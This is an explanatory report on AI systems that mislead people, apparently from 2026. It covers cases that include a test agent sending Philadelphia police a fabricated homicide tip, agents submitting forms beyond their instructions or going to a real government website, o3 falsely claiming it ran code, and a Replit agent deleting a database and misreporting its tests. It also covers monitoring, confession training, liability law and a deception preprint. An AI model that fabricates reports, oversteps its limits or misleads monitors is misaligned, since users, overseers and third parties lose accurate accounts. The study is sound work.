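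The September assessment gives good reason to think that the July report concluded too much from the models' statements. It also shows that Mythos 5's statements were a poor guide to the evidence it had seen and to what it would do. It does not establish that Mythos 5 knew the truth and hid it, and Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being misleading. However, Anthropic was investigating its own products and relied heavily on language models to classify the results. It has signed an agreement for an independent investigation by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems.

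### Using explanations that may be incomplete

An incomplete explanation can still be useful. Young credits Baker and colleagues with arguing that a chain of thought can help people notice dangerous behaviour even if it doesn't match the model's internal calculations. Even after its reassessment, Anthropic trusts written reasoning and follow-up answers more than its other methods, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them.

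The incidents support both sides of this argument. Anthropic tested whether one of its automated monitors, a language model that reviews transcripts for dangerous behaviour, would have caught them. The monitor would have flagged the research model's break-in, largely because that model wrote about the harm it had done. It would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated.

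An admission in a chain of thought is therefore stronger evidence than a reassurance. In Young's study, when an answer obtained without authorization influenced the model, the model acknowledged that answer in its reasoning about four times in five. Someone checking the reasoning for this fault would find most instances, but couldn't rule the fault out just because the reasoning didn't mention it.

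Admissions also need careful interpretation when they follow a leading question. Opus 4.7 at first claimed to have authorization in 75 percent of its answers. When the researchers then asked who had granted it and whether it covered a real company's system, the model conceded every time that it did not. The concession was correct, but a model that tends to agree with its questioner might have made it whether or not it was true.

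An ordinary user can't measure a model's internal activity but can change its input. Someone who suspects that a chatbot is only agreeing with her can ask the same question in several new conversations, leaving her opinion out of half of them. If the answers regularly differ when she includes her opinion, it is influencing them, whatever reasons the chatbot gives.

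## Agents that report things that did not happen

An *agent* is a language model that acts through tools such as a browser or a command line. Its user may have nothing to check except the agent's own report of what it did, whereas a chatbot's user can still check its answer even if it gives a wrong account of its reasoning. Agents also write to strangers through forms and emails, and those readers can't easily tell that a machine is writing. In July 2026, an agent told the police in Philadelphia about a sighting that had never happened.

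### The tip

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) describes Claude Haiku 4.5 as a small, fast model that is particularly effective at coding and using a computer. In July 2026, Anthropic was running an automated test in which the model invented example tasks for randomly selected web pages and then carried them out. One page was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia Police Department collects information from the public. The page described an unsolved killing and had a tip form.

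Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reproduces what the model wrote. The model began with "I may have information regarding this case" and claimed to have seen "someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the page contained no description of a suspect. It also asked the police to get in touch, but left the name and contact fields blank. It submitted the form at 11:27 p.m. on 18 July.

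Both oddities make sense if the model was imitating the usual wording of tips. Witnesses often refer to "the description" because the police have published one, and they ask for a call because they have left a number. The model produced these phrases without the facts that normally go with them.

The department's system flagged the message as spam, so it never reached the unit that vets tips. According to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, officials did not explain why it was flagged, so it is unclear whether the same message with an invented name and phone number would have got through. Fox 29's *Anthropic AI test generates fake homicide tip on Philly police website* reports that the department also requires a person to review every tip, but a reviewer can't easily recognize a false tip that sounds like an ordinary one.

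Under the working definition, the tip was a false signal that deceived nobody, because no investigator read and believed it. A detective who believed it would have falsely concluded that someone had seen a possible suspect and that a person was offering to talk about it.

### What the instructions left out

Anthropic had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, make purchases or submit anything destructive. The company acknowledges that the instructions "did not rule out form submissions". A false homicide tip could count as destructive, but the model would have had to recognize that the tip was false, so the rule offered little protection against the model's own poor judgment.

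Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, argues in PhillyVoice that a human worker given the same list would still know not to send the police an invented eyewitness account. She recommends telling agents what they may do instead of only what they may not. A rule that allowed the model only to read pages and fill in fields would have prevented the tip, even if nobody had thought of police forms in advance. It would also have made the test less realistic, since many useful web tasks end with clicking "submit".

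The pages were chosen at random, so whoever wrote the instructions could not know which ones the model would visit. This made it even harder to list everything the model must not do, because a sentence that is harmless in a search box can be a false statement in a police form.

Two other cases show that a more specific instruction would not always have been enough. In another evaluation, Anthropic told Haiku 4.5 to stop before the final submission of a form. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, the model submitted the form several times because it expected another confirmation page. An unreleased research model was supposed to practise on a copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, or the model closed it by accident, the model went to the real website and submitted the form there.

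### The delay

Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it. According to @IT's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題* (2026), the company began reviewing records of its models' actions in July, starting with cybersecurity tests that were supposed to have no internet access, and later extended the review to tests that used live websites. This order helps explain the delay. Anthropic also runs each evaluation task hundreds or thousands of times, which produces far more records than people can read.

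Most accounts say Anthropic notified the police on 7 October and met them the next day. However, a note at the end of Anthropic's report says it shared the finding on 8 October, as soon as its technical review was complete. Both dates could be right if the company made contact on the 7th and explained the details at the meeting on the 8th.

The department called it "unacceptable" that the city waited more than two months to learn of the tip. Anthropic did not know about the tip for the first 72 of the 81 days between it and 7 October, so better monitoring would have saved much more time than a quicker phone call. The last nine days are still hard to justify as time for a technical review, because the police could have found and discarded the tip with only its date and wording.

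On 9 October, the Trump administration said it now required AI companies to address security incidents involving their models and notify affected parties, Bloomberg reporter Ghaffary wrote in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*. A duty to notify can shorten the time between a company discovering an incident and affected parties learning of it, but not the time the company takes to discover it.

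### Anthropic's account and the police's

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) grouped the tip with other cases of models submitting forms, exploiting software flaws and getting around access restrictions. Anthropic considered these cases "significantly less severe" than the break-ins it had reported in July and September, and wrote that they had "minimal real-world impact". For the tip, it concluded that Claude appeared "to have only been producing example content" rather than trying to mislead anyone to achieve a goal. It said further analysis might change its view of the cases.

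The details of the case support this reading. The task called for an example, the message was generic, and nothing suggests that the model would have gained anything if a detective had believed it. The test would have gone the same way if nobody had opened the tip. Anthropic was more cautious than it had been in July, when it relied too heavily on its models' own statements. According to *Anthropic рассказала как ИИ-агент отправлял ложные доносы в полицию* (2026), an article on the Russian site iXBT, the company stressed that a model's explanations of its actions can't reliably establish its motives.

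Anthropic attributes most of the incidents to "persistence", in which Claude works around an obstacle instead of stopping. This fits the research model that went looking for the real government form, but not the tip, because the model in that case did what the test asked and nothing had blocked it.

The police said their safeguards had limited the message's impact, but that it was no less serious for an AI system to be "presenting fabricated information as though it came from a person", whatever the cause. Their objection is reasonable, since the impact was small only because of a spam filter that Anthropic did not control and had not known it was relying on. The company may be right that the model did not aim to deceive anyone, but that is little help in judging how much harm the next such message could do.

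Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an AI oversight laboratory, called it encouraging that Anthropic had disclosed the incidents voluntarily. But he said the incidents showed the need for "independent, credible, third-party verification", Bot Mutiny reports.

### Claiming to have run code

Transluce tested an early version of o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in April 2025. *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model* (Chowdhury, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) describes conversations in which o3 claimed to its user that it had run Python programs, although it had no tool for running code.

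In one conversation, a user asked o3 for a large prime number. The model supplied a number and claimed to have tested it with a program. When the user pointed out that the number was not prime, o3 blamed a copying mistake and claimed to have lost the real prime by closing the session. In another conversation, o3 claimed to have done a calculation on a 2021 MacBook Pro and copied the results into its answer.

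The team then had another language model question o3 in many more conversations and searched the results for false claims. They found that o3 frequently made up actions and defended them when challenged. OpenAI's o-series reasoning models also made false claims about running code more often than its GPT models. These conversations don't show how often an ordinary user would have encountered false claims, because the questions were meant to provoke them.

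OpenAI's later *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that o3's answers misrepresented its reasoning or actions in 4.8 percent of a large sample of conversations representative of ChatGPT traffic, compared with 2.1 percent for GPT-5's reasoning version. These figures cover more than invented actions. OpenAI relied on an automated monitor that read the models' chains of thought, so it would have missed misstatements that left no trace there.

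Chowdhury and colleagues suggested several causes but could not test them because they had no access to o3's training. Some of the false claims may be ordinary hallucinations. Training that rewards a correct final answer may also teach a model to guess instead of admitting that it can't do what the user asked. People who rate answers usually can't see whether any code ran, so they may reward a confident claim that it did. A model that had a code tool during much of its training may also keep writing as if it had one when the tool is missing.

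Another proposed cause is specific to reasoning models. The software discards o3's private reasoning after each answer. If the user then asks how o3 found the number, the model has the number and the earlier conversation, but not the reasoning that produced it. An accurate answer would be that it doesn't know, but the model has learned to be helpful, and a plausible story about a Python session looks more helpful than admitting it doesn't know.

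An agent can misreport a step even when the step worked. In the 2026 Instinct case, an agent gave a wrong account of how it had logged in. A successful login doesn't reveal this kind of error, because any working method leads to the same page. But someone deciding which password to change, or whether the agent exceeded its permissions, needs to know which method it used.

### How a report departs from the record

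An agent works in a loop. The model writes a command, and ordinary software carries it out and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. After enough rounds, the model writes a final message for the user, which it generates like any other text. The results of its commands usually influence this message, but nothing guarantees that the message matches them.

Suppose a user asks an agent to fix a program and run its 40 tests. The testing software runs out of time after 31 tests, all of which passed, so the agent's record contains 31 passes and an error message. If the agent reports "I fixed the bug and all tests pass", the report is false because nine tests never ran. But it resembles many messages that programmers have written at the end of a job, and it agrees with almost everything in the record.

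In this example, the model had the correct information and did not use it. With o3's prime number, there was no record of a test because none had taken place. The Philadelphia tip was supposed to be an invented example, but the model put it where a reader would take it for testimony.

Users are unlikely to notice a false report from its wording alone, because an agent that really ran 40 tests might write the same sentence. Automation bias makes them even less likely to catch it, because people hand work to agents partly to avoid checking every step.

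### Building the report from the log

The most direct remedy is to generate the factual parts of the report without the model. The software that carries out an agent's commands can log each command, its time and its result. A simple program can then fill in the factual parts from the log. In the example with the 40 tests, it would write "31 passed, 0 failed, 9 not run", whatever the model wrote in its summary.

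A program can also compare the model's claims with the log. If a model claims to have run Python but the log contains no call to a code tool, the log is more reliable, because the model can't add an entry just by writing that it ran code. This check would have caught o3's claims about its MacBook. It would also help detect a wrong account of a login if the log records which credentials the agent used.

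A log is less useful for judging whether an action achieved its purpose. The website in Philadelphia accepted the form, so a log would have recorded a successful submission. A report based on that log could have accurately stated that the agent had sent the police a tip, but a reader might have concluded that the police had received it, when it was in a spam folder. Similarly, the valve light at Three Mile Island indicated the command sent to the valve, but people took it to indicate the valve's actual position.

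A log also doesn't help if nobody reads it. Anthropic had a transcript of the false tip from the night the model sent it, but didn't find it until ten weeks later. Lior calculates that if agents carry out a million tasks a day and go wrong once in 10,000 tasks, they will make about 100 mistakes a day. People can't find these by reading everything, so companies need software that picks out the records worth reading, such as every case where an agent submitted a form on an outside website.

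Anthropic has since built such software. When the company tested it on the cases in the October report, it detected and blocked all of them. But Anthropic already knew about these cases, so the result is weak evidence of how well the software will catch new kinds of mistakes.

### Checking the outcome

A separate check of the result doesn't rely on the agent's report. If an agent claims to have booked a table, the user can ask the restaurant. If it claims to have fixed a program, another system can run the tests on a fresh copy that the agent can't alter.

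In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was trying out a coding agent from Replit when it deleted his live database, despite his instruction not to make changes. By Lemkin's account, the agent had also covered up faults with invented data and false reports about its tests. It then told him that he couldn't restore the database. He tried anyway, and the restoration worked, as The Register reported that month. If he had believed the agent without checking, he would have lost the data permanently.

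OpenAI's figures for GPT-5 suggest that training can reduce false claims of this kind. OpenAI trained GPT-5 to be more honest about tasks that were impossible, poorly specified or missing an essential tool. On a test of deception in coding tasks, its deception rate was 16.5 percent, compared with 47.4 percent for the older o3. A user whose agent misreports one difficult task in six still has to check the results.

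Outcome checks can miss errors, like the tests in Wen and colleagues' programming experiment, where a program could pass the two simplest tests and still be wrong. Outcome checks also come too late for some actions. Checking police records would have revealed the false tip only after the agent had sent it.

### Asking before sending

Actions that can't be undone have to be checked before they are taken. Lior argues that anything an AI company's agents send into the real world should be checked first. A person who saw the tip's text next to the police website's address would probably have stopped it at once.

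OpenAI trained Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, to ask for confirmation before risky actions such as buying something or sending an email. The *Operator System Card* (2025) describes a test on 607 tasks in 20 categories of risky action. Operator asked for confirmation in 92 percent of the cases where it should have. That would prevent most accidents, but an agent that fails to ask in the other 8 percent can still send many messages that nobody approved.

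Haiku 4.5's repeated submissions show one way such training can fail. The model was supposed to stop before the last step but misjudged which step was last. It is more reliable to have the software hold every outgoing form until someone approves it. The agent's understanding of the page then doesn't matter, because clicking "submit" sends nothing by itself.

People can also approve things without reading them. Anthropic's *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approved 93 percent of the permission prompts they saw. Most of those requests were probably reasonable, so the figure doesn't show that users were careless. But someone who has clicked "yes" dozens of times in an afternoon is less likely to read the next request closely. Confirmation works better if the software asks for it rarely and shows exactly what will be sent, and to whom, instead of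 the agent's summary.

Anthropic's tests ran automatically, with nobody there to approve anything. The company told the police that it had ended the process that produced the tip and added a validation step for future tests. It has also turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its safeguards work reliably. Without a connection, an agent can't send anyone a false tip, even if its instructions are incomplete. But this measure covers only the company's own tests. Search Engine Journal notes that the report announced no change to web access in Anthropic's customer products.

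### Training models to confess

OpenAI has tried asking the model for a second report with different incentives. In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025), Joglekar, Chen and colleagues trained a version of GPT-5 to write a "confession" after its answer. The confession lists the instructions the model was supposed to follow, including implied ones, states whether it followed each one, and mentions anything it was unsure about.

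Training rewards the answer and the confession separately. The reward for the answer may be imperfect in the ways that lead models to bluff. The reward for the confession depends only on whether it is honest, as judged by another language model, and admitting a fault there doesn't lower the reward for the answer. Suppose a model claims to have run tests that it never ran, and the claim gets full marks. If the model admits this in its confession, it keeps those marks and gets the second reward as well, whereas repeating the claim risks losing the second reward.

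OpenAI tested the method on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. Averaged over these tests, the probability that the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess it was 4.4 percent. The share of violations left unconfessed depends on how often the model misbehaved. If it broke instructions in 40 percent of cases, it failed to confess about a tenth of its violations, but if it broke them in only 10 percent, it failed to confess almost half. The training improved honesty only modestly, because the model already confessed to many faults without it.

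A confession is also generated text, and it is no more connected to the log than the first report was. The researchers found that most of the missing confessions came from confusion rather than an attempt to hide something, as one would expect if the model doesn't recognize its own mistake. Haiku 4.5 evidently took the extra confirmation page for granted when it submitted those forms, so it might not have confessed to anything. With the homicide tip, it had broken no explicit rule, and a confession would have helped only if the model had inferred the rule that Anthropic forgot to write.

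Confessions are more promising for faults that leave evidence the model can still read, such as a skipped test or a tool that returned an error. They also require few resources, and a developer can use them to decide which logs to examine first. However, an agent confesses after it has acted. A confession about a false tip would have reached Anthropic sooner than the company's review did, but only after the tip had reached the police website.

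## The Air Canada chatbot and liability without intent

Unlike the false tip in Philadelphia, a wrong answer from the chatbot on Air Canada's website deceived someone, a customer who bought two full-price tickets because of it. In February 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay compensation, without finding that anyone had meant to mislead.

### What the chatbot told Jake Moffatt

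Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto, and asked the chatbot about bereavement fares, which are reduced prices for people travelling because of a death in the immediate family. According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the chatbot answered that people who "have already travelled" could claim the lower price by sending in a form "within 90 days of the date your ticket was issued". The words "bereavement fares" in that answer linked to a page with the airline's policy, which excluded requests made after the trip.

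Moffatt also phoned the airline, and an employee quoted about $380 for each flight (all amounts are in Canadian dollars). There is no evidence that the two discussed applying for the reduction afterwards. Moffatt paid $794.98 to fly out and $845.38 to fly home, and applied for the reduction on 17 November. The following February, after many emails, Moffatt sent Air Canada a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. A representative admitted that it contained "misleading words" but pointed to the link.

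Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked. A language model may have invented the 90-day rule, or an employee may have put it in a script by mistake. Either case fits the working definition of accidental deception, as long as nobody wanted customers to believe the rule.

### Five elements, none of them intent

Moffatt had no lawyer and did not name a legal claim. The tribunal treated the complaint as *negligent misrepresentation*, which can arise when a seller doesn't take reasonable care to make its statements accurate and not misleading. Moffatt had to show that each of five elements was more likely than not:

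1. **A duty of care.** Air Canada owed Moffatt one because it was selling a service and Moffatt was its customer.
2. **An untrue, inaccurate or misleading statement.** The chatbot's answer contradicted the airline's own page.
3. **Negligence.** The tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to ensure that the chatbot was accurate.
4. **Reasonable reliance.** Moffatt believed the answer, and had no reason to know that one part of the website was right and another wrong.
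5. **Damage.** Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute if the full fare had been the only option.

Fraud would have been much harder to prove, because Moffatt would have needed evidence that someone at the airline knew the answer was false or didn't care whether it was true.

The negligence finding has the least evidence behind it. The tribunal did not describe how Air Canada had built, tested or updated the chatbot. It relied on the airline's failure to explain why customers should trust the policy page more than the chatbot, or why they should have to compare the two. A company with records of careful testing might have a better defence, so the decision does not make companies liable for every wrong answer. It is also a small-claims ruling that does not bind other courts.

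Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called it "a remarkable submission". He answered that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. The argument would have been weak even if Moffatt had been chatting with a person, since companies are generally liable for what their employees tell customers at work.

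The tribunal awarded $650.88 in damages, the difference between what it thought Moffatt had paid and what the flights would have cost at the bereavement rate. Interest and fees brought the total to $812.02. (The two ticket prices in the decision add up to $10 more than the total it used, so the damages appear to be $10 too low.)

### The American test

Moffatt had to prove a loss, but the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency, can act against a misleading practice before anyone has lost money. The FTC set out its test for deception in a policy statement (FTC, 1983) and later restated it (FTC, 2016). A statement, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances and is *material*, meaning likely to affect what they choose or do.

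If an American hotel chain's chatbot wrongly told guests they could claim a discount after their stay, a reasonable guest would probably believe it. The FTC presumes that explicit claims are material, and generally treats information about cost the same way, so the answer would probably meet the whole test even if no guest had yet booked a room.

Intent still helps the FTC prove a case. If a seller meant its words to carry a particular meaning, the agency presumes that consumers who understood them that way were reasonable. But meaning no harm is not in itself a defence.

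The word "reasonable" means that companies aren't liable for unusual misunderstandings, such as the FTC's example of a customer who thinks all Danish pastry comes from Denmark. When a company aims a message at a particular group, such as children or terminally ill people, the agency considers how a reasonable member of that group would understand it. It also judges the overall impression instead of isolated phrases, so a chatbot's confident tone could count against its operator. Presenting a claim as an opinion may not protect the operator. If a chatbot wrote "Having checked our policy, I think you qualify" without checking anything, it would misrepresent the basis of its opinion.

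The test is harder to apply to a chatbot that is usually right. An advertisement gives everyone the same message, but a chatbot might answer a question correctly 999 times and wrongly once. The wrong answer is likely to mislead the person who reads it, while the service as a whole is unlikely to mislead a typical customer. The 1983 statement doesn't settle whether the agency should judge the single answer or the whole service.

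The FTC avoided this difficulty in its case against DoNotPay by challenging the company's claims about its chatbot rather than a particular false answer. DoNotPay had advertised the chatbot as "the world's first robot lawyer", and the agency alleged that the company had not tested whether its work matched a human lawyer's. Under a settlement that became final in February 2025, DoNotPay had to pay $193,000 and warn past subscribers about the service's limits.

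### "Purposefully" and "effect" in the EU AI Act

Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* quotes Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act as banning "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, with the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour. "Purposefully" suggests that someone must intend to manipulate or deceive, but "effect" suggests that an unintended result is enough.

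The European Commission published guidelines on Article 5 of the EU AI Act in February 2025. According to *Prohibited practices*, a page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, the guidelines are not binding, but they show how the Commission reads the law. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the original proposal covered only systems intended to modify behaviour, and that lawmakers later added unintended effects. Under the guidelines, deceptive techniques can break the ban even if neither the company supplying the system nor the company using it intended to deceive anyone. The law firm Freshfields likewise describes these techniques as presenting false or misleading information with the "objective or effect" of deceiving people.

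Under the guidelines, a company can likewise break the ban on manipulative techniques without intending harm. It does not break the ban if the manipulation is incidental and the company took appropriate steps to prevent and limit it.

But the ban covers few ordinary chatbot errors. The Future of Privacy Forum reports that the guidelines exclude misleading information caused by hallucinations if the provider has warned users about them. The distorted behaviour must also cause significant harm, or be reasonably likely to. Overpaying by $650 for two flights would probably not count as significant harm. The assessment takes into account scale and how vulnerable the affected people are, so the same error might be judged more serious if it affected thousands of bereaved customers.

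An older EU law, the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, fits a case like Moffatt's better. Under that law, a practice materially distorts behaviour if it is likely to influence an average consumer's decision to buy.

### Judging the statement itself

*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) proposed judging AI systems by what they state instead of by the consequences, because the harm from a false statement is expensive to trace and some people never find out that they were deceived. Under its standard, AI systems should avoid *negligent falsehoods*, which are statements that are unacceptably likely to be false when the system should have been able to recognize this.

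They considered requiring honesty instead, meaning that a system should state only what it believes. But it is unclear what a language model believes, and a developer could make a system hard to interpret so that nobody could prove it dishonest. Training that rewarded both honesty and a useful falsehood might also produce a system that believed the falsehood.

Whether a falsehood is negligent depends on what information the system had, what AI systems of the time can understand, and how accurate answers on the subject need to be. The reason for the false statement doesn't matter. Air Canada's policy was one click away from the chatbot's answer, so a system designed to answer questions about fares should have been able to state it correctly. If the chatbot had no access to that page, Evans and colleagues would plausibly hold the airline or the developer responsible for not providing it.

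One way to test for negligence is to put other AI systems in the same position. Suppose a sales chatbot claims that a hat blocks almost all ultraviolet light, when it blocks only one type, UVB. If nearly every comparable system would answer more accurately or say "I don't know", the claim is negligent.

Another method gives each statement two accuracy scores between 0 and 1. Evaluators with access to all the known evidence give one score, and a group of benchmark AI systems gives the other. A statement is negligent only if both scores fall below a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 0.3, the results might be:

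| Statement | Evaluators' score | Benchmark systems' score | Negligent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A refund rule that contradicts the company's own page | 0.02 | 0.05 | Yes |
| A widely accepted finding that later proves wrong | 0.05 | 0.90 | No |
| A surprising claim that turns out to be true | 0.95 | 0.20 | No |

The benchmark can't be the chatbot under investigation, because a company could then escape blame by using a weak chatbot. As the benchmark systems improve, the standard becomes more demanding without anyone rewriting it.

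To judge a whole system, evaluators could average these scores, but then a large number of half-truths would count for more than a blatant falsehood. Evans and colleagues suggest measuring the severity of each falsehood as

severity = (1 − accuracy)^a,

where a higher value of *a* gives more weight to the worst statements. If *a* is 1, two half-truths with an accuracy of 0.5 are as bad as one statement with an accuracy of 0. If *a* is 3, it takes eight.

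This standard is narrower than the FTC's because it covers only false statements. A chatbot could meet it while omitting a crucial condition or choosing true facts that give a false impression. Evans and colleagues suggest that users ask follow-up questions, such as whether a knowledgeable third party would find the answer misleading. That works only if the system doesn't defend its earlier mistakes, so they also propose testing whether it does. The early version of o3 would have failed such a test, since it blamed a copying error for its false prime number.

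### Whether strict liability would make chatbots evasive

Moffatt had to prove that Air Canada was careless. Under *strict liability*, a company would have to pay for the harm from any false answer, however careful it had been. Customers would not have to investigate how a chatbot was built and tested, which they are badly placed to do. The main objection is that companies would make their chatbots refuse questions or hedge every answer.

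For example, suppose each chatbot answer saves an airline $5 in staff time and saves the customer $4 worth of waiting. One answer in 100 is wrong and costs the customer $650, so the average loss per answer is $6.50. Answering is worthwhile overall because the combined benefit of $9 exceeds that loss. But an airline that had to cover every loss would spend $6.50 to save $5, so it would do better to switch the chatbot off. If it were liable only for carelessness and had taken reasonable care, it would keep the chatbot running, and one customer in 100 would lose $650 without compensation.

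Strict liability also gives the airline a reason to improve the chatbot. If it could cheaply halve the error rate, the average loss would fall to $3.25 per answer and the chatbot would pay for itself again. The objection is therefore strongest where errors are hard to reduce and customers gain much more from the answers than the company does. A question about the company's own refund rules fits these conditions poorly, because the company decides the right answer.

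Companies that are liable for negligence still have an incentive to make their chatbots evasive. Evans and colleagues acknowledge that a system can meet a truthfulness standard by making no statements at all, and that their proposal could lead to caveats around every sentence. They expect users to prefer chatbots that use caveats sparingly, although the first-person hedges that put off Kim's participants also made the participants' answers more accurate.

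### Whether a disclaimer protects the operator

Moffatt could have checked the chatbot's answer by following the link in it, but the Civil Resolution Tribunal did not accept this as a defence. Air Canada also relied on its tariff, the terms on which it carries passengers, but described these terms without supplying the text, so the tribunal found that it had not proved a contractual defence. The decision therefore leaves open whether a clear disclaimer in the contract would have protected the airline.

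The FTC's policy statement warns that a disclaimer in fine print may not correct a misleading claim, and that accurate text may not correct a false headline, because reasonable people may read only the headline. A company that uses deception to draw a customer in may have broken the law even if the customer learns the truth before buying. A disclaimer is more likely to work if it is legible and easy to understand. Placing "Please confirm this with an agent before you book" beside a statement about refunds should therefore be more effective than a general notice that the chatbot can make mistakes.

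General warnings did help OpenAI in *Walters v. OpenAI*, which a Georgia court decided in May 2025. A journalist had asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit, and the answer included a made-up accusation that the radio host Mark Walters had embezzled money. Walters sued for defamation, but the court ruled for OpenAI without a trial. It found that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the output as fact, partly because of ChatGPT's warnings. The journalist also knew that ChatGPT could produce false information, and he soon established that the accusation was false. The court found no proof of negligence and no recoverable damages either, so OpenAI might have won without the warnings.

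Moffatt, by contrast, was using a chatbot that belonged to the company that set the refund rules, and nothing about its answer suggested that it might be wrong. A warning is more likely to protect an operator if it changes what a reasonable person would believe, and a notice under every answer may not do that.

An operator can avoid much of the problem with fixed rules by having ordinary software display the official text whenever someone asks about them. If Air Canada's chatbot had shown the relevant lines from the bereavement page, Moffatt would have known before booking that he could not apply for the bereavement fare after the trip.

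## How to tell an accident from a strategy

Suppose a program flips one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it to its user. On average, it trades and hides the fact in a quarter of its runs. The record of such a run looks like deceit, but the two flips are independent, and neither depends on what the user would believe. If one coin is weighted to favor trading nine times in ten and the other to favor hiding just as often, the share rises to 81 percent, but the program still doesn't hide its trades in order to mislead anyone.

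The example comes from a September 2026 preprint, *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026). Shkolnikov uses "deceit" only when a system misrepresents what it knows in order to mislead someone and achieve an objective. The preprint describes four mistakes that lead people to infer deceit from a misleading output, and tests for them on two open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. Its only author is an independent researcher, so until others repeat the experiments, the reasoning deserves more weight than the exact figures.

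### Asking a model what it had in mind

People who suspect that a chatbot misled them often ask it afterwards what it was doing. Shkolnikov uses a guessing game to show why its answer can be unreliable. A user tells a model to choose a number from 1 to 10 secretly and reply only "DONE". Several turns later the user asks for the number, and the model answers 7. This doesn't show that the model had 7 in mind all along, because it generates each token from the text so far, and nothing in that text records a 7. If two games have identical text up to that question, the model is in the same state in both, so it can't have been holding 7 in one and 3 in the other. The difference first appears when it answers. Shkolnikov calls the mistake of taking a later report for an earlier choice *deferred commitment*.

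In the experiment, the models' answers ranged across all ten options. When the prompt stated that the secret choice was option 8, the models gave that option a probability of about 99.9 percent, so they could stick to a secret choice that was written in the text. Once a model had named an option, its later answers matched it about 99 percent of the time. A user who double-checks will therefore usually get the same answer again, even though the model had not made a choice before she first asked.

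The argument doesn't apply to a reasoning model that privately writes "7" before it replies "DONE", as long as the software keeps that private text. If the software discards it, as it did with o3, the model has to reconstruct its earlier reasoning from the visible conversation.

### When chance picks the answer

If a model gives the true answer a probability of 80 percent and the software samples answers in proportion to their probability, about a fifth of runs will produce a false answer. *Selection misattribution* is the mistake of treating one of those runs as evidence that the model favoured the false answer.

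Shkolnikov showed the models a twenty-line equipment log and asked yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether more than four items had gone offline. Sampling software often discards unlikely tokens before choosing one. After this step, the false answer was still available in only 123 of 480 cases for Gemma and 31 of 480 for Qwen, and about one in five answers sampled in those cases was false. Chance can therefore explain only a small share of false answers to questions this simple, but it is still a reason to run a prompt many times before drawing conclusions from one bad answer.

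### Changing what the recipient knows

A model may consistently favour a falsehood without gaining anything from it. Shkolnikov calls it *utility misattribution* to assume that such a preference exists because misleading someone pays. The trading example has four possible combinations:

| What happened | Model favours admitting a trade | Model favours denying a trade |
|---|---|---|
| It traded | True | False, and protects its gains |
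| It did not trade | False, and gains nothing | True |

A model that answers "no" to every question would deny the trade in both rows, and so would appear to favour only the profitable falsehood, as a strategic model would. Shkolnikov therefore also reversed the questions, so that concealing the trade sometimes required a "yes".

The main experiment adapted a trading scenario that other researchers had used to test GPT-4. A trading system called Alpha receives a confidential tip about a merger and buys shares. Its manager, Amy, then asks whether Alpha had non-public information before the announcement. In one version, the prompt states that Amy knows nothing about the trade beyond Alpha's report. In the other, she has already seen the tip. Concealing the tip can't mislead her in the second version, so a preference for concealment that depends on misleading her should weaken.

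With no money at stake, Amy's ignorance raised the preference for concealment by 33 percentage points in Gemma and 13 in Qwen. The effect was much larger on questions where "no" was the concealing answer (59 points in Gemma and 25 in Qwen) than on those where "yes" was (8 and 1).

Another possible explanation is that the models answered more truthfully because the prompt had just repeated the answer to Amy's question. The sentence about what Amy knows also states that someone told Alpha about the merger before it was public. A follow-up experiment with more closely matched sentences was inconclusive, so the original result suggests but doesn't show that Amy's beliefs made the difference.

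Researchers can also change what a system gains by misleading. In one version of Shkolnikov's experiment, concealment protected the profits, and in another it forfeited them. A system that conceals for money should stop when concealment loses money. But telling Alpha to maximize returns increased Gemma's preference for concealment by 12 points when concealment paid and by 3 points when it lost money. For Qwen, the increases were 9 and 4 points. This looks more like playing a shady trader than pursuing profit. However, the models did poorly on questions that checked whether they understood the payoff rules, so they may have lost track of which answer made money.

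### Whose plan it was

The fourth mistake Shkolnikov describes, *emergence misattribution*, is to assume that a model devised a deceptive strategy when the prompt or the training data may have supplied it. Similarly, a person who reads out a misleading script can deceive an audience with a plan that someone else made.

To test this, Shkolnikov gave the models either a motive for concealment or the same motive plus the tactic of attributing the trade to public analysis. Spelling out the tactic raised the preference for concealment by about 48 points for Gemma and 24 for Qwen. The gap remained large when the models could reason first. Shkolnikov had not preregistered this experiment, and it shows only that the motive had less effect than the instruction. Models that concealed the tip without the instruction might have worked out the tactic or copied it from their training data.

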